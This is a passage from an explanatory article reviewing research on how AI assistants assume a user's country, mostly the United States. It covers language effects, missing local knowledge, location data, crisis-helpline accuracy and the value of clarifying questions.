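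For example, when asked the drinking-age question in Portuguese, a base model might answer "18", while the tuned version might answer "18 in Brazil, 18 in Portugal and 21 in the United States". Both replies are correct for people in Brazil and Portugal, but the longer one adds to global bias.

### Does mentioning the United States count as bias?

The example shows a weakness in the measure. Any reply that includes the US answer raises the observed share, even if it labels every answer with its country. The expected share assumes that a model gives one country's answer each time, so replies that list several answers will tend to push the observed share above it.

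No single score separates a labelled list of countries from a silent guess. Suppose a model answered every question with a correct, clearly labelled list of all the countries that share the language, plus the United States. It would mislead nobody, but the US answer would appear in 100% of its replies and its global bias would be about 0.74, far worse than Grok 4's. A model that answered every French question for France without saying so would have a global bias close to 0 while giving many people in Mali and Haiti the wrong answer. The regional bias score would reveal the second model's preference for France.

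Regional bias can also penalise a complete answer. Suppose someone asks in German for the national currency, and the model replies that Germany and Austria use the euro and Switzerland uses the franc. Because two countries share the euro, the formula gives Germany and Austria an expected share of 40% each and Switzerland 20%. The reply matches all three once, so each has an observed share of 33%. Switzerland's regional bias is therefore 1.67 and Germany's is 0.83, as if the model had favoured Switzerland. This happens because the expected shares assume a model that picks one country at random, so a model that covers all three appears biased.

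Replies without a concrete answer distort global bias in the opposite direction, because they can only lower it. In 18.2% of replies, the judging model found neither a correct local answer nor the American one. These included refusals, off-topic replies and hedged answers, and a clarifying question would also count. The share ranged from 5% to 51% across models, and models that gave fewer concrete answers scored lower on global bias. When Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded these replies, the ranking of models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The comparison between models is therefore reasonably reliable, but a low score alone does not show that a model handles location well.

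There is a sound reason to count added American answers, though. For most of the 11 languages, the United States isn't one of the locales, so a model that needs a foreign country for comparison could choose any other. The American drinking age is no use to readers in Brazil and Portugal, and a model that keeps supplying it treats the United States as the world's reference point. But the choice of countries is sometimes sensible. The Korean reply about telephone codes named the United States, Canada and Japan, where many Korean speakers live, and a user who asks in Korean for "my" country code might well be in one of them.

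Erasure is the clearest harm to someone who needs a correct answer, and it occurred in 6.5% of replies. Selection is harder to interpret, because a model that says 911 in Spanish may be defaulting to Mexico, which has the most Spanish speakers, rather than to the United States. Intrusion, the largest group, leaves the user with the right answer and some extra text.

In the tuning result, the correlation of 0.95 between longer lists and higher global bias is consistent with tuning making models favour the United States as a comparison. It does not show that tuned models replace the local answer with the American one more often, which would require evidence that erasure rises after tuning.

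### Language steers the country, and the United States stays in view

The two studies seem to conflict. Wang and Suresh found that switching from English to Chinese almost eliminated replies based on American rules, but Mor-Lan and colleagues found the US answer in half of all replies in other languages.

Most of the gap comes from how the two studies counted replies. Wang and Suresh gave each reply one label, so a reply in Chinese that explained both Chinese and American tax would count under "several countries". LocQA would count the same reply as containing the US answer. Its 50% also includes coincidental matches with the US answer, such as a weekend of Saturday and Sunday. LocQA's nearest equivalent to Wang and Suresh's 1% is its erasure rate of 6.5%, though that is an average over 11 languages and different questions. The remaining difference may reflect how much text about China exists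 in Chinese.

The two sets of results are consistent on the main points. Changing the language usually changes the country a model assumes. In English, models tend to assume the United States, even if they come from China. When a reply in another language brings in a foreign country, it is often the United States.

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with more realistic English questions. It tested whether assistants use what they know about a person, with requests such as a recommendation for a reliable mobile carrier. When four models from 2025 and 2026 had no information about the user, their replies to location-dependent requests suited the user's country about 10% of the time, compared with 99.7% when the prompt stated the country. Without that information, most replies assumed the United States or another Western country. The measure is strict, because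 a general reply or a clarifying question would also have counted as a failure.

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used English questions that people had asked chatbots about subjects such as health, money and law. It counted a reply as a failure only if the question gave no sign of the country and the reply presented American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. A reply that clearly labelled its information as American passed, so this count avoids LocQA's main problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in about 9% of replies on average without web search and 13% with it. Search significantly reduced failures only for Gemini.

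The 9% rate is far below the 74.5% in Wang and Suresh's forced condition, but it includes many WILDSEEK questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as "Foods high in protein". The failure rate must be higher among questions that depend on the country. The 9% figure is also uncertain because people found this kind of failure hard to identify. When two of the researchers labelled the same replies, their agreement on American bias, measured by kappa, was 0.28, and it rose only to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. On the four other criteria for which Ceron and colleagues give a figure, kappa after discussion was about 0.8 or higher.

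### Possible causes

None of these studies establishes why models behave this way. Wang and Suresh offer two explanations, one about the text models learn from and one about the later training that makes them assistants.

The first is that text in a given language links subjects such as tax to particular countries. If English pages that mention income tax usually go on to mention the Internal Revenue Service, a model trained on them will tend to do the same. Wang and Suresh note that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), only about 8% of them in languages other than English. They suggest that Chinese text links the same subjects to institutions in mainland China, which would explain why models so reliably give answers for mainland China when prompted in Chinese. Their results fit this account, because models built in China also gave answers for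 the United States when prompted in English.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, provide some evidence from training data. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings or words and counted how often each form appeared in public datasets. American forms were more common in all six datasets used to train base models and all 21 used for later training. Across those 21, 76% of the matches were American, and the share was 83% in the tuning data that drew on human feedback.

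Nayeem and Rafiei tested ten language models, five base models and their tuned versions, on pairs of sentences that differed only in using an American or a British form. All ten assigned the British version a lower probability, and the gap was larger in every tuned version than in its base model. Even StableLM 2, a small model from a British company, wrote replies closer to American English about 74% of the time on factual questions, and 70% of the time when the prompt requested British English.

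The word counts are evidence about dialect, not about laws or emergency numbers. A page in American spelling may explain Australian tax, and a British newspaper may report on an American election. A dataset with more American spelling plausibly also contains more about American institutions, but the word counts do not measure that.

The other explanation is that American preferences enter when people rate or write example replies. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine small models from 2023 at different stages of training. They used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. After tuning, the models' answers moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia.

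They also examined a reward model, which scores possible replies so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. On a set of opinionated questions about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. This bias did not appear to carry over to the chat model trained with the reward model, so a strong preference in the feedback may not show up in the finished assistant.

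Human raters are also an incomplete explanation, because GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preference ratings for three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied. American raters could have influenced those three models only indirectly, through GPT-4's own training or through the example replies used at an earlier stage. In a separate test, models had to guess a secret word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. The gap in favour of Americans widened mostly when the models learned from example replies, and the preference ratings added little.

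## Do models lack the local facts, or choose the wrong ones?

Asking the person in Leeds for their country helps only if the model has learned the British tax date. If it hasn't, the person replies "the UK" and gets another wrong date. The fix is then more training data or a search tool. Experiments that name the country in the question show how often asking could work, and the results depend heavily on the kind of fact.

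### What naming the country changes

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked models questions with two options, one American and one from another country. For example, a model had to say whether George or Sergey was a common name "here". Half of the prompts began with "I live in [country]". The researchers wrote prompts of both kinds in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. They subtracted the score for local-language prompts that did not name the country from the score for English prompts that did.

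Across seven models, this gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model built for multilingual use. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the 70B version. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, greatly reduced the gap.

The two scores are for different languages, so part of the gap may come from the models being better at English. The results for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, show that the difficulty of the questions also matters. Guessing would score 50%.

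| Questions | No country named | No country named, model steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% |
| First names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Cultural questions written by OpenAI's o1 | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

Linking Turkey with Ankara rather than Chicago takes very little knowledge, so the 57-point gain on cities is weak evidence about whether models know a country's tax law. On CulturalBench, naming the country raised accuracy by 11 points, but 14% of the answers were still wrong.

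When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o declined to choose in 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. This is reasonable, because a question about "here" reveals little about where the user is.

### Steering a model towards local answers

The "steered" column comes from an experiment on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the activations for prompts that included, say, "I live in Turkey" and for similar prompts without it. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, which captures what naming Turkey changes inside the model. They then added it at one layer while the model answered a question that named no country:

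new activations = old activations + α × (average with the country − average without it)

Steering raised the share of local answers for Turkey from 56.0% to 70.1%, compared with 91.3% when the prompt named the country. For Russia the share rose from 55.1% to 74.4%, and for France only from 59.7% to 67.2%. Steering adds no new text for the model to read, so the extra correct answers must come from something it had already learned.

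A vector could also raise the score just by pushing the model away from the American option. To check this, the researchers gave the model options from several countries, so rejecting the American one was not enough to find the right answer. They built a vector from the other countries' vectors and still saw a similar improvement.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) examined activations in three open models, using 9,261 test situations about customs in 75 countries, such as whether a host in Indonesia should open a present immediately. Naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country. This suggests that when no country was named, the models' activations were already close to those for the United States. Naming the country improved the advice most where it changed the activations most.

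In another condition, the prompt gave both the country and the local custom. The table shows how often the models' written advice fully matched the documented custom.

| | No country | Country named | Country and custom stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 58.2% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 63.2% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 51.9% | 74.5% | 95.5% |

Naming the country reduced Qwen's failure rate from 48.1% to 25.5%, a 47% reduction. The reduction was 38% for Gemma and 26% for Llama. Most of the remaining failures disappeared only when the prompt supplied the fact itself.

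Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of those remaining failures. With the country identified and two options to choose from, Gemma picked the right one 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It probably recognises some customs that it doesn't mention when it writes its own advice.

### Errors that survive a named country

LocQA includes a version of this test. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", and counted how many of each model's errors were the US answer. US answers made up a larger share of the errors in more accurate models. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with accuracy above 70%.

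The 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the errors were American, or that better models give more American answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10% of its errors are American, it gives four wrong American answers. If another gets 90 right and 30% of its errors are American, it gives three. The judging model was also told to record the US answer even if a reply mentioned it only as a comparison, so some of these errors may be wrong local answers that also mentioned the US one.

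The result still matters for clarifying questions, because these prompts already contained everything the user could have supplied. When a prompt includes "Locale: Mexico" but a strong model answers for the United States, asking the user for their country won't help.

Models can also work out the country but fail to use it in their answers. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as a French shop's website or the format of a phone number. The user then asked a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. With two clues, the best models almost always identified the country, but they gave the answer in that country's units much less often.

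Telling the models to infer the user's background before answering closed most of this gap, although smaller models still lagged. An assistant can make this inference without asking the user anything.

The same experiment suggests that models may not have a single default country. With no clues, they mostly declined to guess where the user was. When they did guess, their most common answer was the United States, yet they preferred metric units.

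### Separating the country from the language

A wrong answer in Yorùbá about Nigeria could mean that the model knows little about Nigeria or that it handles Yorùbá badly. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by asking 100 questions about population and health statistics in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. They asked equivalent questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every question named its country, so the model's default country did not affect the answer. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

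| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Each row compares the models' scores across countries in a single language. In English, they score about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. The columns show how scores for each country change with the language. From English to Yorùbá, scores fall by 22 points for the UK but only 9 for Nigeria, where the models already gave fewer correct answers in English.

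Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the larger problem. The three strongest models scored 66–79% on the British and American questions in English, but no model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language. Letting the models answer Nigerian-language questions in English changed average accuracy by less than two points, so difficulty expressing the answer did not cause the low scores.

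But a model that fails to produce a fact may still have learned it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to each one. Without reasoning first, the same models could not reliably answer separate questions about 25–33% of the facts. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The standard was strict, since a model had to answer four differently worded questions about each fact, including two that reversed it.

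NaijaFacts asked models for the answer alone and did not test whether surrounding text would help them recall the Nigerian figures, so its conclusion that models lack these facts goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The conclusion is still plausible, because most of the figures appear in tables inside PDF reports, which models probably learn from less well than from Wikipedia's prose. Afolabi and colleagues expect looking up official tables to help more than further training.

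The 100 questions are also a narrow sample. The answers to 81 of the Nigerian ones come from a single survey report, so a model that had learned that report would do far better.

A wider test in English covered all 54 African countries. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 97.7% of the questions about politics and 95.8% of those about culture, but only 26.0% of those about statistics. Emergency numbers are probably more like the politics and culture questions, because they rarely change and appear on many pages. A tax threshold that changes every year may be more like a statistic, but none of these tests covers enough tax or employment law to confirm this.

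### Whether the language of a question affects recall

*NaijaFacts* found that models did worst when asked about Nigeria in Yorùbá. An earlier study, *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025), seems to suggest the opposite. It tested 14 open models in 13 languages with about 800 questions such as "In which country is Mumbai located?" Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time when the question was in the language linked to the correct country, such as Hindi for Mumbai, and 9.9% of the time in other languages. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 35% and 66%.

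Aggarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that models store facts separately by language. But the correct answer to every question in the matching language was the country linked to that language. A model that answered "India" to every question in Hindi would get every Hindi question in this group right. Some of the difference may therefore come from models guessing the country from the language, rather than from better recall.

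Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, avoided this problem by naming the country in every local question. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages and compared each language with English on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set was about local matters and the other needed no local knowledge. They used the second set to estimate how much worse the models were at the language itself, then removed that effect:

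knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

The scores are on a log-odds scale that adjusts for question difficulty. For Chinese, they averaged 0.48 on local questions and −0.44 on general ones, so the knowledge gap was 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92. The gap was positive, favouring the local language, in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Without the correction, English did as well or better on local questions in most languages, although four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually did better in the local language.

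Translation could inflate this result. The local questions were originally written in the local language and the general ones mostly in English. Any meaning lost in translation would therefore lower the English score on the local questions and the local-language score on the general ones, and both would increase the knowledge gap. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the translated local questions, which reduces the problem.

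The two findings are compatible. Asking in Yorùbá may give a model better access to some Nigerian facts, but the model's weak Yorùbá can cancel that benefit, and the answers users get are not corrected for that weakness.

### When sharing knowledge weakens local answers

Developers want models to be able to use facts learned in English when they answer in Korean. One approach, cross-lingual alignment, makes a model process a sentence and its translation in more similar ways. This helps with a question like what percentage of the human body is water. When a user asks for the emergency number, though, it may weaken the model's only clue to the user's country, which is the language of the question.

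*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured this trade-off by applying four alignment methods to Gemma 3 12B in six languages. Average accuracy on general academic questions rose by 0.3 to 2.3 points, depending on the method. All four methods lowered accuracy on questions about everyday local life that did not name the country. The largest drop was 3.4 points, from a method that gained 1.9 points on the general questions.

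Adding a vector for local context recovered some of the loss, as in the earlier steering experiment, so the training had suppressed some local knowledge without deleting it. The vector worked best in deeper layers than the ones where steering towards English helped with general questions. The researchers could therefore combine the two methods and improve both scores.

The most strongly aligned models responded less to steering, and Han and colleagues conclude that some local knowledge was permanently lost. That is hard to establish from the failure of one technique. Asking the same questions with the country named would test this more directly, because a model that then answered correctly would still have the fact.

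### What a clarifying question can repair

A clarifying question can at best establish which country the user means, so the improvement from naming the country in the prompt is a good guide to the most that asking can achieve. In the LUCid experiment, almost every reply suited the user's country once the prompt stated it, so asking could have fixed nearly all the failures. It could have fixed between a quarter and a half of the failures on the customs that Arif and colleagues tested, and none of those in *NaijaFacts*, where every question already named the country.

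The person in Leeds is probably in the first situation. The end date of the British tax year is stable and widely published, and a current model told that the user is in the UK will very likely give it correctly. But someone in Lagos who asks for the latest fertility rate may still get a wrong figure after naming their country, and may even trust it more because the assistant asked. The assistant needs to look that figure up, and knowing the country tells it which statistics to search.

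Asking is also the wrong remedy when the user has already mentioned HMRC or a landlord in Leeds. The assistant should use that information instead of making the user repeat it. Asking also does not improve a model's ability in a language such as Yorùbá.

Supplying local facts can make a model's advice worse if those facts are wrong. When Arif and colleagues named the country but stated the opposite of its real custom, the share of correct advice fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than with no information. A model that finds an outdated tax threshold may repeat it even if it has learned the right one.

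## Does it help when the system knows where the user is?

An assistant doesn't need to ask which country the user is in if the product already provides it. Location data usually identifies that country, and it is much stronger evidence than the language of a question. But experiments from 2026 show that models do not always use it, and some questions are about a country other than the one the user is in.

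### How an assistant receives a location

Every internet connection has an IP address, which commercial databases match to a country and, less reliably, to a city. OpenAI automatically uses this address to work out the general area a person connects from, partly for security and partly "to provide more accurate responses".

An IP address shows where the connection joins the public internet, which may not be where the user is. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server the user chooses, so someone in Leeds who picks a server in New York appears to be in the United States. If a company routes traffic from all its offices through headquarters, its staff appear to be there. Mobile phones abroad often send data through their home operator, so a British tourist in Spain may still appear to be in Britain.

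A phone or laptop can also report its own position. ChatGPT gained this option in March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* (2026). The setting is off by default, and OpenAI says that phone users may be able to share an approximate position instead of a precise one. A VPN doesn't normally change the position a device reports, so that position is a better guide to where the device is than its IP address. It is also far more detailed than necessary for answering a question about the tax year.

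Saved memory is another source of information about where a user is. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco. If that user asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. Memory can also hold facts that a network address can't reveal, such as that an American in London still files US tax returns. But memory can go out of date. If the San Francisco user moves to Lisbon, an old entry could lead ChatGPT to suggest Californian restaurants or to answer a question about employment rights using Californian law.

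Developers who build their own products on a model get none of this automatically. Their software sends requests to the model from their own server through an application programming interface (API), so the request's IP address doesn't show where the user is. Developers can fill in a location field instead. In OpenAI's web search tool, this field takes a country, region, city and time zone, all empty by default.

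When a developer supplies no location, the system may still assume one. *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a post by the developer davidg707 on OpenAI's forum, reports that the search tool then places the user in the United States. A reply called this expected behaviour and said that the application is usually best placed to decide whether to provide a location. If the report is right, a Polish company that supplies no location could build an assistant that treats all its customers as Americans, for reasons unrelated to the model's training.

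Some products deliberately give the model very little information about the user. Duck.ai, which gives people access to several companies' models, sends the date, the user's time zone and a preferred system of units. DuckDuckGo, which runs the service, guesses the units from the region of the user's IP address without saving the address. These details help with questions like "What time is it?" and "How hot is it?", but they may not reveal the user's country, because most of the world uses metric units and places as far apart as Berlin and Lagos have the same time in winter.

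Even an unreliable address can outweigh the language of a question. In the earlier example of someone asking in Japanese for the local emergency number, the chance that the user was in Japan came to 78%. Suppose that 95% of such users abroad have a foreign address, and that 2% of those in Japan do because they use a VPN. For a user with a foreign address:

P(Japan | foreign address) = (0.78 × 0.02) ÷ (0.78 × 0.02 + 0.22 × 0.95) = 0.07

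Both rates are assumptions. If 10% of the users in Japan had a foreign address, the result would be 27%, and the assistant should still stop assuming Japan.

### Changing the language and the connection separately

That calculation shows what an assistant could infer. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested what ChatGPT does by varying the question's language and the connection's location independently. The experiment collected 234 replies on 29 and 30 August 2026, 162 from ChatGPT's website and 72 from OpenAI's API. Żatuchin used the website while logged out, connected through Tallinn, Berlin, Oslo and Istanbul, and sent each question six times in fresh browser sessions.

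The main question asked for accounting software for freelancers. Local companies sell this software in all four countries. The question has no single correct answer, but good answers depend on the country, much as they do for a tax question, because the software has to handle national rules on VAT and invoices.

| Connection in | Question in | A leading local product | Replies naming a global product |
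|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | Lexware, 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Berlin | English | Lexware, 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Berlin | Turkish | Lexware, 5 of 6 | not reported |
| Oslo | Norwegian | Fiken, 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Oslo | English | Fiken, 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | Paraşüt, 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Istanbul | English | none | 6 of 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | Merit Aktiva, 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
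| Tallinn | Russian | Merit Aktiva, 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tallinn | English | none | 6 of 6 |

Location data helped with the Turkish question from Berlin and the Russian question from Tallinn. An assistant that relied on language alone would have recommended products for the wrong country in both cases. In Berlin, ChatGPT replied in Turkish but mostly recommended German products, and it stated its assumption with the words "if you work as a freelancer in Germany". Few of the Berlin replies included Turkish products, which dominated the replies in Istanbul. The replies in Tallinn included Estonian products and no Russian ones.

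In English, the location had much less effect. ChatGPT named no local product in any of the 12 English replies from Tallinn and Istanbul. In two of the six from Tallinn, it mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that VAT and electronic invoicing favoured a locally focused system over an American one, but then listed five global products and no Estonian one. Similarly, the models that Miao and colleagues tested could identify a user's country but often answered in another country's units.

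Żatuchin concludes that the language determines whether ChatGPT offers local suppliers at all, and the connection determines their country. That is a little too strong. English made local products less likely, but half the English replies from Berlin still included Lexware, a local product.

A global product could still be a sensible suggestion, because someone who writes English in Tallinn may need software in English. But this doesn't explain the two replies that favoured a local system and then failed to name one. Estonian accounting firms also publish English documentation for foreigners who run companies through the country's e-Residency programme.

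Żatuchin repeated the test with a control category, project management software for a small marketing agency. ChatGPT recommended global products such as ClickUp and Asana and never named a domestic one, whatever the language or connection. Żatuchin chose this category believing it lacked strong domestic suppliers, but Germany has several, including awork and Stackfield.

Żatuchin's revised explanation is that language matters for products that national law regulates. Accounting software must follow a country's tax rules, while an agency in Oslo can use the same project planner as one in Berlin. If this is right, questions about tax and employment should show the language effect too. But accounting software and project planners may differ in other ways, such as how much a few global brands dominate each market. Testing the explanation would require a third category with domestic suppliers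 but no national rules, which the experiment didn't include.

Six replies per combination can establish only the largest differences. If language made no difference, a split of 6 out of 6 against 0 out of 6 would arise by chance about once in 460 times, but a difference at least as large as Merit Aktiva's (6 out of 6 in Estonian, 4 out of 6 in Russian) would arise nearly half the time. ChatGPT's top recommendation also changed between identical attempts for four of the six software categories tested from Berlin and four of six from Oslo, so a single reply is poor evidence of how it usually answers.

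The experiment covered one company's assistant and one wording per category, and it can't show whether the model or its web search was responsible. An English search may return more pages about global brands. Żatuchin is also chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which paid for the study and sells measurements of how companies appear in AI answers, and so has a commercial interest in the finding that firms should measure this in local languages. Żatuchin discloses the interest and has published the records of all 234 replies, so others can check the counts.

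### News searches by four kinds of user

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied the same two factors in a much larger study. The researchers turned 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries into questions and sent them, in 49,207 requests, to four language models with web search and to three search engines. The four models' APIs accept a country code, so the researchers could place a user in Peru or the United States without a VPN.

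They imitated four kinds of user. For each, the table shows the models' share of news outlets from the event's own country, minus the average share for search engines, in percentage points.

| User | Location | Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Event's country | Local | −9.2 | −3.6 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Tourist | Event's country | English | +1.0 | +5.9 | −7.6 | −3.7 |
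| Diaspora | United States | Local | −4.1 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Foreigner | United States | English | −0.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The four models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, at roughly 30% to 38%. Local users' language and location both matched the event's country, yet this was the only group for which all four models used less domestic news than search engines did. Each row of the table has its own baseline, so the table doesn't show that local users received less domestic news than tourists.

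Kerche and colleagues also measured how widely each system spread its attention across news outlets. Suppose you pick two replies at random and then one outlet from each. C is the chance that you have picked the same outlet twice:

C = average over all pairs of replies of [shared outlets ÷ (outlets in one reply × outlets in the other)]

effective number of outlets = 1 ÷ C

If every reply listed four outlets and every two replies shared exactly one, C would be 1/16 and the effective number would be 16.

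By this measure, Perplexity seems to have made almost no use of the country code. Across all nine countries, its effective number of outlets was 47 for local users and 44 for the diaspora, who differ only in location, and 118 for both tourists and foreigners. Changing the language more than doubled the number. Claude's number did vary with location, from 128 for local users to 91 for the diaspora. Developers who fill in the location field therefore still need to check that it changes the answers.

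All four models are old, and the events date from April and May 2025. The study also measured sources, and a foreign newspaper can give a correct answer. Sometimes it may even be the closest source. In one of the Venezuelan events, the Trump administration asked the US Supreme Court to remove legal protections from Venezuelan migrants, which American reporters were well placed to cover. The results are better evidence that models can neglect a location than that they give local users wrong information.

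### Crisis lines

A wrong guess about a user's country is most serious when the user may be suicidal and needs a helpline. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, recommends matching helplines to the user's location and language. It warns that sending someone to a closed or non-existent helpline can deepen their distress and erode trust. A number that works only in another country could do the same.

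Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots in a study published in August 2025. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 24 were built for mental health and five were general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers sent each chatbot a series of increasingly alarming messages based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess risk. They rated 15 chatbots' handling of the crisis as marginal, 14 as inadequate and none as adequate.

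In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care first gave a phone number for another country, and most of those numbers were American. Such apps often use another company's model through an API, which could explain the mistake if their developers didn't pass on the user's location. But even after the researchers entered a location, only just over half of the apps gave the right number. The rest either lacked the number or failed to use the location, so better location data would not have helped.

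In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) rated their concern about the study's methods as low to moderate. They reviewed 11 studies and found that none had evaluated chatbots across cultures.

The Verge, a technology news site, had a better result in December 2025. ChatGPT and Gemini, two of the most widely used assistants, gave numbers that matched the tester's location. But a test from one location can't show how often they succeed or whether they do as well in countries with fewer services.

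Some companies now supplement the model's own choice of helpline with listings based on the user's location. When a small separate model detects a possible risk of suicide in a conversation on Claude.ai, the site displays a banner with sources of help. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a verified network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic says the listings vary with the user's location and gives as examples the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada and Samaritans in the United Kingdom. OpenAI also uses ThroughLine to provide resources by location.

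With this design, ordinary software looks up the number in a directory that people keep current, so the model doesn't have to infer the country or remember the number. The lookup still depends on having the right location. If it relies on the network address, someone in Leeds using a VPN server in New York would see 988, which doesn't work from a British phone. OpenAI also refers people outside the United States to Find A Helpline, a directory of services by region. People who use another company's app built on Claude don't see the Claude.ai banner, so they get this help only if that company adds something similar.

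More recent tests have mostly examined whether chatbots refer people to help at all. In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude suggested calling or texting 988, the American crisis line, and persisted when users tried to change the subject. That number is right for an American teenager, but the finding doesn't show what a teenager in Warsaw would see.

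*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in October on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, describes the same pattern in DistressBench, a test from the AI company Scale AI. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but gave no referral in about 35% of test conversations, most often in longer ones. Voss's headline is misleading because the 35% refers to conversations, not chatbots.

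A referral rate doesn't show whether the phone numbers suited the user's country. The 2025 result of 18 out of 23 is too old, and too heavily based on specialised apps, to represent the leading assistants of late 2026. A simple new test would be to send the same messages from a dozen countries, in the local language and in English, and call or look up every phone number the assistants give.

### When the user's location is the wrong country

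A reliable location is almost enough to determine which emergency number to give, what the mains voltage is, or whether drivers can turn right on a red light. It is only a clue to which country's tax rules apply. A consultant from Leeds working in Madrid for three weeks may connect from Spain every day, but she still files her tax return with HMRC.

Location can also make an answer worse. When the woman in Chicago asks about her mother's house in Puebla, the word "Puebla" is the only sign that she needs an answer based on Mexican law, while her network address, her phone and perhaps a saved memory that she lives in Illinois all suggest otherwise. An assistant should therefore give more weight to what a message reveals about its subject than to where it was sent from.

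Sometimes the message contains no such word, as when the consultant in Madrid asks only when the tax year ends. If the assistant replies only with 31 December, the date Spain's tax year ends, it has guessed the country from accurate location data without saying so, and she may not notice the error. The Turkish replies from Berlin avoided this problem by naming Germany at the start, so a freelancer from Istanbul who was in Berlin for a week could have seen at once that the list did not apply to them.

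## When is asking worth the user's time?

The consultant in Madrid could have told the assistant in a few words which country taxes her. Whether a question would have been worth her time depends on how likely the assistant's best guess was to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much the question would bother her. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's instructions to its models, which describe this trade-off. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate it.

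### The decision rule

Whether asking is worth the user's time depends on the value of information, the expected improvement in an outcome from learning something before acting. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

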